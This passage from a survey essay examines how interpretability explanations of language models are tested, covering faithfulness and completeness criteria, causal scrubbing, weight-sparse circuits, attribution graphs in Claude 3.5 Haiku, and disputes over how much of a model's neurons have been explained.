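Faithfulness alone can mislead, because a model may contain two separate circuits that can each perform the same task. Each would be perfectly faithful, so a researcher who found one would have no reason to look for the other. Something similar happened when Wang and colleagues ablated all the name movers in GPT-2 Small at once. The score difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over the copying, so a simple necessity test would have suggested that the name movers hardly matter.

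*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* found this kind of compensation on ordinary text too, even when only one head was ablated, although it was noisy and incomplete. Possibly 30% of it came from a rescaling step that reacts to any change in the size of the residual stream. So a model can partly recover from an ablation without a backup for the missing part.

Wang and colleagues therefore added a completeness criterion. If the circuit contains everything the model uses, then removing the same parts from both should affect both equally. For every subset $K$ of the circuit,

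$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small. Even 26 heads have 67 million subsets, so nobody can check them all. Random subsets, and whole groups of similar heads, gave small gaps. But a search that added heads to $K$ one at a time, looking for the worst case, found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original score difference. By this criterion the circuit fails.

The third criterion, minimality, rules out padding. For each part $v$ of the circuit, there should be some $K$ such that

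$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

is large. The set $K$ is there because a backup can hide what $v$ does until the backup is gone too. Every head changed the score by at least 1% of the original difference, which is enough to show that it does something but perhaps not much.

Wang and colleagues also tested a cruder circuit that left out the backup heads and some heads that lower the score of the right name. It matched the model more closely than the fuller circuit did, with a faithfulness gap of only 0.1, so measuring faithfulness alone would have favoured the worse explanation. Removing random subsets or whole groups of heads easily showed that the cruder circuit was incomplete.

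### Causal scrubbing

These criteria test which heads matter, but not whether the descriptions of those heads are right. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) tries to test both by identifying which activations should be interchangeable if the description is true.

Suppose a small model receives three numbers and has to say whether either of the first two is greater than 3. Somebody claims that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, part D combines their answers, and part C is irrelevant. For the input (5, 6, 7), where the right answer is "yes", the test would go like this:

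1. Start at the output, which reads D. According to the claim, only D's answer matters, so pick another input at random for which D should also answer "yes", such as (8, 0, 4).
2. D reads A and B. For A, pick an input whose first number is also above 3, such as (9, 1, 2). For B, pick one whose second number is also 3 or less, such as (1, 2, 8).
3. A supposedly uses only the first number, so keep the 9 and give A random values for the other two. Do the same for B, keeping only the 2.
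4. Take C's activation from any random input.
5. Run D on this patchwork, record the loss, and repeat for many starting inputs.

If the claim is right, the model should perform as well as before. If somebody has mixed up A and B, A will receive a random value for the number it checks, and the model will make mistakes.

Redwood Research replaces a part's activations with those from other real inputs, rather than with zeros. This is because people who say a part "doesn't matter" normally mean that its activations carry no relevant information, and rarely that the model would work just as well if they were set to zero.

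The researchers tried the method on a small transformer that judges whether a string of brackets is balanced. Two versions of their explanation recovered 88% and 84% of the performance, and a more specific one that combined them recovered 72%. But the combined version had a loss of 1.22 nats, higher than the 0.57 a program would get by giving every string a 26% chance of being balanced, which was the share of balanced strings in the data. As with SAEs, the percentage looks respectable because it is measured from a very bad zero point, in this case the loss after shuffling the right answers at random.

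Hubinger considered causal scrubbing as a basis for his proposed safety standard, but noted that an explanation could pass by claiming that the whole model matters for every behaviour. That claim allows no swaps, so the model's performance does not change. The test checks whether the explanation is sufficient, but not whether everything in it is necessary.

A reply from Redwood described experiments that partly dealt with this. The researchers were using gradient descent to search for explanations, with a penalty for size, measured by how many dimensions of the residual stream an explanation includes. An explanation also had to withstand an adversary, which could add back parts left out as unimportant and try to change the predictions. The penalty discourages explanations that treat everything as important, while the adversary helps catch those that leave out too much. For example, an explanation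 that ignores the heads working against the right answer can look better than it should until the adversary puts those heads back.

Even according to the reply, this did not address every concern. Causal scrubbing also cannot distinguish two features that always occur together in the dataset, and its score is an average over a set of inputs, so it does not provide the worst-case guarantees Hubinger wanted.

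Buck Shlegeris, one of the inventors, still thinks the metric is by far the most reasonable one, but considers the negative results its main contribution because they led Redwood to give up interpretability research a few months later. Shlegeris thinks other researchers did not take up the method partly because it makes explanations look as unimpressive as they are. In an early comment, the team admitted that it did not really know what a score of 50% meant.

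### What two well-known heads do

Some of the most discouraging numbers concern induction heads, which many researchers regard as one of the field's clearest discoveries. An induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. If a text mentions "Mr. Dursley" and later reaches "Mrs. Durs", the head finds the earlier "Durs" and predicts "ley". In the standard account, a head in an earlier layer marks each token with the one before it, and the induction head uses these marks to find which token to copy.

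The Redwood post *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* tested the standard account of these heads in a two-layer model without MLPs. The model's loss on the tokens selected for the test was 0.160 nats, and it rose to 0.213 when the induction heads ran on an unrelated text. When the heads received only the information they are supposed to use under the standard account, the increase was 35% smaller.

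Testing each part of the account separately showed where it was wrong. The claim about what the head copies recovered 90%, the claim about how it identifies the right place recovered 79%, and the claim about how it selects what to look for recovered only 51%. The heads use several preceding tokens and draw on early-layer heads that the account ignores. Adding these details raised the total to between 86% and 91%, although the version that recovered 91% made less specific claims about the mechanism.

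The test used tokens on which induction tends to help, and scores were lower when all tokens were included. That fits the sceptics' estimate in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* that a program doing strict induction, with exact matches only, would recover perhaps 10–20% of the loss effect of the heads it replaced. Nanda did not dispute that these heads do other things, but he took the heads as evidence that models have some understandable structure. He expected many variants of induction, such as matching longer phrases.

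Nanda's own best example was head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small, which does copy suppression. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text, the head lowers that word's score. Restricting the head to this behaviour preserved 77% of its effect on the loss across ordinary text. A narrower description, which also specified what information determines where the head attends, preserved only 30–40%.

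Wang and colleagues had already found the same head in their circuit, among those that lower the score of "Mary", and guessed that it might help the model hedge against confident mistakes. The later work explained the head's behaviour on ordinary text, where it does much more than handle Mary and John. This is a good reason to test a label outside the task it came from. The sceptics still considered 30–40% too low, since they thought explanations of large models would need to reach about 99%.

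### The score depends on the ablation

The 87% for the Mary-and-John circuit depended on how the test was run. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same. It then retested the circuit with several combinations of reasonable choices.

Ablating the connections between heads, instead of whole heads, raised the median score to well over 100%, meaning the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. This result is awkward because Wang and colleagues had defined their circuit by its connections, so the new test was arguably closer to their claim. Using activations from another sentence instead of averages lowered the score, and so did ablating at every token position.

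The method of averaging also affects how closely a circuit appears to match the full model. Suppose the full model's score differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3.2 and 2. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 104%, but calculating a percentage for each sentence gives 80% and 200%, which average 140%. Wang and colleagues used the first method. When Miller and colleagues used the second, the circuit's percentage rose substantially.

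These averages also hid many single sentences on which the circuit did far better or far worse than the model. A few outliers scored tens of thousands of percent, presumably because the model itself barely preferred either name. A circuit has not reproduced the model's behaviour on a dataset if its errors merely cancel out in the average.

Even when a model's true algorithm is known, which circuit counts as correct can depend on how researchers test its connections. Miller and colleagues showed this with tiny transformers whose weights are compiled from a program. One of these models calculates what fraction of the characters so far are "x". One connection in it carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every input of the same length. If researchers replace that connection's activation with one from another input of the same length, nothing changes, so by this test the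 connection is not part of the circuit. If they set the activation to zero instead, this removes the position information and the model breaks, so the connection now counts as part of the circuit.

Both answers are right, because the two ablations test different things about a program that is already understood. With Mary and John, averaging over other sentences about people tests how the model chooses between names. Zero ablation also tests how it predicts that a name should come next. Miller and colleagues conclude that researchers have to specify the ablation and the metric, as well as the dataset, to define the best circuit.

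### Several circuits can pass

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) applied stricter statistical tests to six published circuits. They tested whether the circuit and the model were equally likely to outperform each other on a random input, whether any of the model's performance remained after the circuit was removed, and whether any of the circuit's connections were unnecessary.

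Two circuits in compiled models behaved as they should. An induction circuit in a toy model passed two of the three tests, and a circuit for completing Python documentation passed one. Both GPT-2 Small circuits failed all three. One is the Mary-and-John circuit, and the other completes sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.

Both circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections, so their failures don't mean they are arbitrary. But Shi and colleagues could delete about half of the connections in the circuit for years, and about a fifth of those in the circuit for names, without making either less faithful. Each published circuit therefore contains smaller circuits that are equally faithful, and they cannot all be the exact set of connections the model uses.

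A faithfulness score supports a narrower claim than researchers often make. It shows that certain parts of the model are enough to do the task about as well as the whole model does, on one dataset and with everything else held at particular values. It does not show that no other parts could do the task, or that the model normally does it this way. Researchers might therefore remove a circuit for a harmful behaviour and later discover that a backup circuit also produces it.

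This problem is more serious the more the competing circuits differ. The two circuits for the Mary and John task share most of their heads and handle repeated names in much the same way. None of these studies found two completely different algorithms in GPT-2 Small that both passed every test. The objection holds without such a finding, because anyone who claims to have found *the* mechanism has to rule out the alternatives, and passing a faithfulness test does not do that.

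### Models trained to have small circuits

The problem may lie in the models. A neuron in an ordinary transformer has thousands of connections, which makes it hard to isolate a circuit cleanly. Most ways of finding smaller circuits, including Anthropic's attribution graphs, first replace parts of the model with something more interpretable, so the circuit may partly reflect the replacement. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained new models that should not need this replacement. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

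The OpenAI team trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two continuations. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15 nats, or a probability of about 86% for the right answer. On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same loss on its training data.

One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the circuit for this task, one neuron detects any opening quotation mark and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head uses the first neuron to find where the string began, and copies the type of mark to the string's end. The circuit has 12 nodes (such as a neuron, or one channel of an attention head) and 9 connections. Researchers can follow every step of this circuit and of another, for closing nested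 lists, which has 7 nodes and 4 connections.

The ablation was also stricter than the one for Mary and John, because Gao, Rajaram and colleagues replaced each removed node with its average over all the training data. An average over similar sentences would have preserved some useful information, such as the fact that a string was open and needed closing. With the broader average, the circuit has to compute that information itself. The circuits passed this test, and ablating only the few nodes inside them severely damaged performance on the tasks.

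The list circuit also led to a surprising prediction. It measures how deeply brackets are nested by averaging a signal over all the preceding text, so a long list should dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets. The full model did make this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This is better evidence than the ablation scores, because nobody had chosen the circuit to fit those cases.

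There are still reasons for caution. The researchers picked three tasks for close study because the circuits looked simple, and each took about a day of work. They chose the nodes to make the circuit perform the task rather than match the full model on every input, so a circuit could in principle succeed in a slightly different way from the model. The central neurons and channels in the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections, and the explanation uses 9 of them. The other 32 presumably do something on other text, where some of the nodes do respond to other things.

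A bigger limitation is that these models are small and built for the purpose. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) acknowledges that large parts of the computation remain unexplained even in these models. The technical paper says that sparse models are very inefficient to train and run, and are unlikely ever to match frontier models. A year later, Barez and colleagues still report that models are hard to keep interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and that sparse training takes substantially more compute. So a frontier developer cannot simply use this method to understand the model it already has.

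The OpenAI team also tried to connect the two kinds of model by training a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one. Small networks called bridges translate activations between the two at every layer. During training, the team ran hybrids that switched from one model to the other partway through, and penalised any difference from the ordinary model's predictions. If this worked well, researchers could find a circuit in the sparse model and use the bridges to test it in the ordinary one. The team describes its results as preliminary. Yan and colleagues' method of splitting existing weights into sparse pieces has a similar aim but avoids training a model from scratch.

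*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models such as the 70-million-parameter Pythia. This makes it easier to understand a sparse model without first choosing a task. The result also suggests that the interpretability comes from the training method, and that researchers should not expect to find it in the weights of an ordinary model.

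### When an explanation is correct

All these tests compare outputs, but two systems can produce the same outputs in different ways. One calculator might work out 7 × 8 by adding 7 eight times, and another might look up 56 in a table. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, use the term "behavioural faithfulness" for agreement between outputs. They want explanations to have "explanatory faithfulness", which also requires the intermediate steps to match.

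They argue that a researcher's explanation can be compared with one the network already contains. A network that copes with new inputs has picked up regularities in its training data, and its internal computation amounts to an explanation of its own behaviour, which they call the ur-explanation. An explanation $E$ is explanatorily faithful to a model, over a set of inputs, to the extent that the intermediate values $s_i$ it gives for each layer $i$ match the model's activations $x_i$. By this standard, the cruder Mary-and-John circuit should do worse than the fuller one, even though its output is closer to the model's, because it has nothing that corresponds to the heads that make "Mary" less likely.

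The definition also requires a way to say what an activation represents, for which Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt three criteria from earlier philosophical work. For the French neuron in Pythia, the first criterion is that its activation carries information about whether the text is French, which a probe can check. The second is that the model uses that information, which an ablation can check. The third is that the activation can mislead the model. If researchers copy the activation from a French text into a run on English text, the model should become more likely to treat the English as French.

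Geiger (2025) develops the mathematics of this idea in a single framework that covers ablation, causal scrubbing, circuits and SAEs. The framework allows degrees of faithfulness.

Comparing every step catches some explanations that get the right output in the wrong way. Hubinger's problem remains, since an exact copy of the model matches every activation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi answer that an explanation must also compress what it explains in a way that helps somebody understand it, unlike a zip file, which only makes its contents smaller. Researchers must then decide how much accuracy to give up for a shorter explanation, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that this depends on the purpose. Somebody who wants to steer a model roughly can tolerate errors that would be unacceptable in a safety guarantee.

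"Closely match" also needs a measure of distance. The obvious measure, which counts every difference in activation equally, may be wrong. It would rank transcoders above Shabalin and Piotrowski's pruned neurons, even though the pruned neurons preserved the model's predictions better.

People may not be able to follow the ur-explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the term Explanatory Optimism for the conjecture that humans can understand the algorithms in networks that generalise, and they argue that mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if this is true. Circuits with nine connections are encouraging evidence for the conjecture, but they come from models trained to have few connections.

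## Counting how much of a model has been explained

A model might contain thousands of circuits as clear as the one for closing quotation marks, or only the few that researchers have found. Coverage is the share of a model that somebody has explained, and it depends heavily on what one counts. Suppose, generously, that researchers fully understand the 26 heads of the Mary-and-John circuit. They would then have explained 18% of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads, about 4% of its 124 million parameters, none of its 36,864 neurons, and one of an unknown number of behaviours.

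Even the 18% is too high, because some of these heads have other functions on other text. Counting features isn't much better, since researchers choose how many features a dictionary has. A team could label every feature in a dictionary of one million, then train a dictionary of 30 million and find that its labels cover only a few percent of it. Counting behaviours is also arbitrary, because researchers can split them as finely as they like. Prompts are easy to count, but researchers have to decide which ones to include.

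### Tracing one answer through Claude

The best-known coverage figure counts prompts and comes from work Anthropic published in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for explaining why a model chose a single token on a single prompt, and applies it to an 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model.

They begin by training a cross-layer transcoder, a sparse network that imitates all the model's MLP layers together. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. With $x^\ell$ for the stream at layer $\ell$, the feature strengths $a^\ell$ and the imitated MLP output $\hat{y}^\ell$ are

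$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W^\ell_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x^\ell), \qquad \hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W^{\ell'\to\ell}_{\mathrm{dec}}\,a^{\ell'}$$

where JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active at a typical token, and its reconstruction error was 21.7%. For the research model, the figures were 10 million features, 88 active and 11.5%.

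The replacement model is the original model with the transcoder substituted for its MLP layers. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's top prediction matched the original's on half of the prompts, but Ameisen and colleagues measured this only on prompts where the original was right but less than 80% confident. This excludes easy tokens that almost any substitute would predict correctly, but it also excludes all of the model's mistakes, which are often what people want explained.

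A replacement that is wrong half the time can't be relied on to explain any single answer, so the researchers patch it for each prompt. They add back the transcoder's errors at every layer and position. They also freeze the attention patterns (the weights that determine how much each attention head draws on each token) and a rescaling step at their values from the original run. The patched model's output matches the original's exactly, but only because of these corrections.

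Freezing these parts also makes the direct effect of one feature on another linear, which allows the researchers to draw an attribution graph. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the errors and the candidate output tokens. The edge from node $s$ to node $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is how active $s$ is and $w_{s\to t}$ is the strength of the connection on this prompt. Adding up all the edges into a feature gives the input that determines whether it is active. A full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so the researchers prune it and group similar features by hand.

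For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph for Haiku has several parallel paths. In one, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for that pair of last digits, which activates another for sums ending in 5. Other paths estimate the size of the sum, one of them at roughly 92, and combining the estimates with the last digit gives 95.

### How complete is a graph?

Error nodes mark where the transcoder failed to account for what the model did, so they can be used to score a graph. The completeness score is the average share of each node's input that comes from features or tokens rather than errors, with more weight on the nodes that most influence the answer. The replacement score is stricter because it counts only the paths to the answer that start at the prompt rather than at an error.

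On one example prompt, the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. A set of ordinary transcoders, one per layer, scored 0.78 and 0.37. The replacement scores differ largely because the paths differ in length. If 80% of the input at each step comes from features, then 64% remains after two steps and 41% after four. Ameisen and colleagues report average path lengths of 2.3 for the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 for the per-layer set. Raising 0.80 and 0.78 to these powers gives 0.60 and 0.40, close to the actual replacement scores.

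But shorter paths aren't necessarily more accurate. When a model builds up the idea of Copenhagen over several layers, the cross-layer transcoder can represent the whole process as a single early feature. In one such case, ordinary transcoders showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing one another from layer to layer. If the model really does this, the cross-layer transcoder's simpler graph leaves it out.

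Pruning lowers the scores further. On another prompt, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness of 0.87. The default pruning cut the graph to 55 nodes and its completeness to 0.70. The diagrams shown to readers are smaller still. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately did not score these diagrams because the diagrams leave out dull but necessary parts, such as the features for "this is a maths problem".

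A score of 0.61 does not mean that 61% of the computation has been explained, because the score counts a feature as explained whether or not anyone can tell what it means. The score also leaves out why heads attend where they do. The method takes the attention patterns as given, so the graph shows what information moved from one token to another but not why.

A graph describes the patched model, so the researchers also have to check it against the real one. For the sum, they pushed the features for "ends in 6" to the negative of their normal values. Haiku then confidently answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. This result seems to support the graph, but when they suppressed "ends in 9", Haiku answered 91 instead of the 92 that the same logic predicts. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into either result.

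Their broader checks also gave mixed results. The influence that the graphs assign to one feature over another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature. They also made the same change in the patched model and in the original. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean identical directions), but the mismatch grew considerably over further layers. They held the attention patterns fixed in both kinds of model, so these checks, too, leave out any effect a change has on where heads attend. A single link in a graph is therefore a reasonable hypothesis, but a long chain of links needs its own tests.

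### A quarter of the prompts

The companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), uses these graphs to study how Haiku performs tasks such as planning rhymes and answering medical questions. The researchers estimate that the graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

The researchers judged this share themselves and acknowledge that it is hard to quantify precisely. They set no threshold on the completeness scores and had no independent raters. They also chose the prompts, presumably with some idea of which would be interesting and short enough to trace, so the figure is not an estimate for the prompts that Haiku's users send. They say that even in the successful cases, their findings capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Someone can be satisfied with an explanation of why Haiku said "Austin" and still know little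 about the hundreds of other features active on the same prompt.

The method works best when a single token contains the interesting decision. It does badly on long prompts, long chains of internal reasoning, and obscure people or topics for which the transcoder has no feature. It also does badly when the model mainly copies something from earlier in the text, because attention does the copying. It is also poor at explaining why a model did *not* do something, such as refuse a harmful request, because the graph includes only active features.

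In a summary published alongside the papers, Anthropic said that understanding the circuits took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words. At three hours each, a thousand prompts would take about a year and a half of full-time work. Each graph explains one token, and a model working as an agent can produce tens of thousands of tokens in one task.

Later in 2025, Anthropic researchers extended the graphs to show which features make a head attend to a particular place. This addresses one of the main causes of failure. There seems to be no newer figure than the quarter, so it is hard to say whether the share has risen. Lindsey, who worked on both 2025 papers, wrote in December 2026 that the team now puts more effort into investigating specific incidents of misbehaviour and catching them as they happen, so a new count may not be a priority.

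### A description for every neuron

Counting neurons gives much higher numbers. A neuron is a fixed part of the model, so unlike a feature, it does not depend on the choice of dictionary. A language model can also write the neuron descriptions.

In 2023, OpenAI tried to explain all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 read texts that activated a neuron and wrote a short description of the neuron. It then used the description to guess how active the neuron would be on each token of other texts. By the project's most generous measure, only about 1.7% of the neurons had a good description, meaning that the guesses correlated with the real activations at above 0.7.

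A year later Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, produced descriptions for all roughly 459,000 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A model drafted several descriptions for each neuron, and a simulator scored each one by how well it predicted the neuron's activity on new text. Transluce then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the best descriptions, and this model wrote better ones than GPT-4o-mini, a commercial OpenAI model. If a neuron counts as explained once it has a description, coverage of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has been 100% since 2024.

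A neuron can have a description and still be poorly explained. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looks at what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron in the same Llama model adds the token "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Transluce's description of when the neuron is active does not mention "John". The neuron's inputs seem to be an unrelated mix of hacking and scripture, but its output is easy to describe.

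Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Each case was an occasion when a neuron was active, so a neuron with different roles in different texts wasn't counted as adding two concepts at once. This way of counting is sensible if the rest of the model can use context to distinguish those roles, but it makes neurons look more specialized than counting the roles of each neuron would.

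Cammarata, who had started the OpenAI project, published the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* in October 2026. He estimates that 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3.

Much of the essay is about why neurons looked so messy before. One of the field's most famous examples was a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it was detecting a V shape they share. He retrained the model with ordinary improvements to its design and found that 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original.

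In language models, he attributes most of the remaining messiness to neurons that develop new functions from old ones as they learn. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might reasonably count two unrelated functions, which would lower the 90% figure.

The rise from 1.7% to 90% reflects several changes. The models are newer and the tools are better, but the standard has also changed, from predicting a neuron's activity token by token to judging whether it has one main function. Applying both standards to the same model would show how much of the rise comes from the change in standard, but nobody has done this.

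### What the technical paper adds

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a Goodfire paper that followed in November. The model is a mixture of experts, meaning it sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, or experts. Ablating the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the chosen experts at every token raised the loss by 2.9%.

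They call this effect modest, but it may not be. On the illustrative scaling curve from the replacement tests, raising a model's loss by 2.9% from 2 nats would make it about as good as a model trained with 31% of the compute. The real figure for this model could be quite different. Still, the weak activations probably do more than their small effect on the loss suggests, and Tigges and colleagues find them the hardest to describe.

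Research agents wrote the descriptions, which Tigges and colleagues then tested. Given only a description, a judge model could tell a passage that activates the neuron from a random one with 95% accuracy. But it is easy to tell a passage about Colorado from a random one, and a vague label such as "American places" would probably do nearly as well as a precise one. In a harder test, the researchers ablated a neuron and put back activations that a model had guessed from the description. Where the neuron was strongly active, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage. The agents could also use a description to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

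These results are much better evidence than a count of labels, because a bad description would fail the harder tests. Automatic scores alone can mislead, as they did with randomly initialised transformers.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. The test fixed the allowed rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model needed to keep. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number of neurons needed per token was about 20 times higher in the largest model. By percentage, large models are cleaner. Somebody trying to explain a single token would have 20 times as many neurons to deal with.

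### Ninety percent or a hundredth of a percent

The essay got an enthusiastic response online, but some experts objected. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) describes his objections, summarising reporting by MIT Technology Review.

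Cammarata's number is at least 9,000 times larger than Hilton's, but the two may not contradict each other. Hilton's remark, as reported, doesn't specify what is being counted. It can't be neurons with a decent label, since even OpenAI's old figure of 1.7% is far above 0.01%. The most natural reading is that Hilton means how much of the whole mechanism has been explained well enough to work out what the model will do. That would fit the centre's research, which *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes as an attempt to estimate how often a model would do something catastrophic without waiting to see it happen.

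A rough calculation shows how a number as small as Hilton's could arise. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, each with 15,360 weights that determine what activates it and what it adds to the stream. A neuron's label might be 20 words long, which would cover almost nothing if a description had to account for every weight separately. This isn't Hilton's calculation, and it is too harsh, because a good explanation should be much shorter than what it explains. But a label still leaves out most of what training put into a neuron, and neurons make up only about three quarters of the model's parameters. Much of the rest is in the attention heads, which none of these neuron counts include.

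The two sides are also talking about different models. Cammarata's detailed figures are for an open model with 32 billion parameters, and the November paper's are for one of similar size. Hilton meant the strongest models, which companies mostly do not release, so outsiders can't check whether those models' neurons are as clean.

Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. The essay is harder to dismiss as a hunch now that the technical paper and Shone and Dunlap's study have appeared. But his other objection still stands, because nobody has yet shown that labelled neurons make it easier to answer a hard question about a frontier model.

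Nanda called the work interesting but did not think it changed the big picture much. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026), Nanda also thinks Cammarata stretches the word "readable" too far. This is consistent with *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), in which Nanda's team announced a move from ambitious reverse engineering to working directly on practical safety problems. Because the team no longer aims to describe every part of a model, it has less reason to care that the parts have become easier to describe.

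Cammarata himself said that some readers had taken the claims too far, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. The disagreement seems to come mainly from that question.

### When every label is correct

A hypothetical tiny model reads a request and either helps or refuses. It has four neurons. The first three are either off (0) or on (1), and the fourth can take any value from 0 upwards.

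| Neuron | Correct label |
| --- | --- |
| $n_1$ | the request mentions a toxic chemical |
| $n_2$ | the writer claims to be a professional |
| $n_3$ | the request is for a work of fiction |
| $n_4$ | the model is about to refuse |

The model computes

$$n_4 = \max(0,\; 2.0\,n_1 - 1.2\,n_2 - w\,n_3)$$

and refuses if $n_4$ is above zero. Now a chemist who is writing a novel asks about a poison, so the first three neurons are all on. If $w$ is 0.9, the sum is −0.1 and the model helps. If $w$ is 0.7, the sum is 0.1 and the model refuses. The labels are the same in both cases, and all of them are true. Somebody with a complete and correct list of labels, and nothing else, cannot work out the answer.

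The label for $n_4$ is also misleading. It only restates what the model does without explaining why, yet it would do very well in a detection test because $n_4$ is active exactly when the model refuses.

One can look up $w$ in a model with four neurons, but the corresponding step is much harder in a real model. Ameisen and colleagues tried to read the connections between transcoder features directly from the weights, without reference to any prompt. Millions of features share one residual stream, so nearly every pair has some connection, including pairs that are never active together. Many of the strongest connections made no sense. Weighting the connections by how often the two features are active together produced a more sensible list, but that list depended heavily on which text the researchers used.

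Clean neurons may not solve this problem. Linsefors (2026) argues in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that models probably don't use superposition in their neurons, where interference would create too much noise, but do use something like it in the residual stream. Linsefors also points out that Bushnaq and colleagues' decomposition of a small model's weights found fewer working MLP pieces than there are MLP neurons. If Linsefors is right, Cammarata could be correct about the neurons, but researchers would still struggle to work out how they connect.

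### Why the parts should be drawn at random

Greenblatt's standard for understanding a model requires the part being explained to be chosen at random, which prevents researchers from picking only the parts they can explain. If only 5% of a model's circuits are simple enough to explain, a team that examines 100 of them will find about five it can explain, and can publish the best three. Readers who see only those three clear explanations can't tell whether 5% of the model's circuits can be explained or all of them.

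Choosing neurons at random stops researchers from skipping the ones that make no sense, and lets them estimate what share of the model's neurons have good explanations. If 50 randomly chosen neurons all have good explanations, researchers can be 95% confident that at least 94% of the model's neurons do. If the true share were lower, this result would occur less than one time in 20. Researchers also have to set their standard for a good explanation before seeing the sample. Otherwise, they could broaden a label until it fits a neuron they had failed to explain.

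Ameisen and colleagues displayed 50 randomly chosen features from different layers of each model, which lets readers judge the features themselves. But they did not randomly select the prompts they traced or the small diagrams they drew from the full graphs. Examining a random feature also tests only whether its label fits. To test how features are connected, researchers would have to pick connections or model answers at random and explain each one they picked.

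Even when the parts to be explained are chosen at random, a test can be too weak if it uses only ordinary text. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), a reply to Goodfire's two publications, the pseudonymous testingthewaters points out that reverse engineering models was originally meant to explain and anticipate surprising behaviour in new situations. A description that fits a neuron on typical web text may not fit it on the strange prompts that matter for safety. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron for Colorado that on rare occasions responds to tornadoes instead, which a small sample of text could easily miss.

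Random sampling is also bad at finding rare exceptions. Even if all 300 neurons in a random sample from Qwen3-32B were explained, about 1% of the model's neurons, or some 16,000, could still be unexplained. If a dangerous behaviour depended on a few dozen of these, the sample would almost certainly include none of those few dozen.

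## Predicting behaviour that has not been observed

Predicting behaviour nobody has seen yet is an attractive test of an explanation because researchers can't keep adjusting the explanation until it fits, as they can with behaviour they have already seen. OpenAI's circuit for closing nested lists passed a small test of this kind when the model made mistakes on long lists, as the circuit implied it would.

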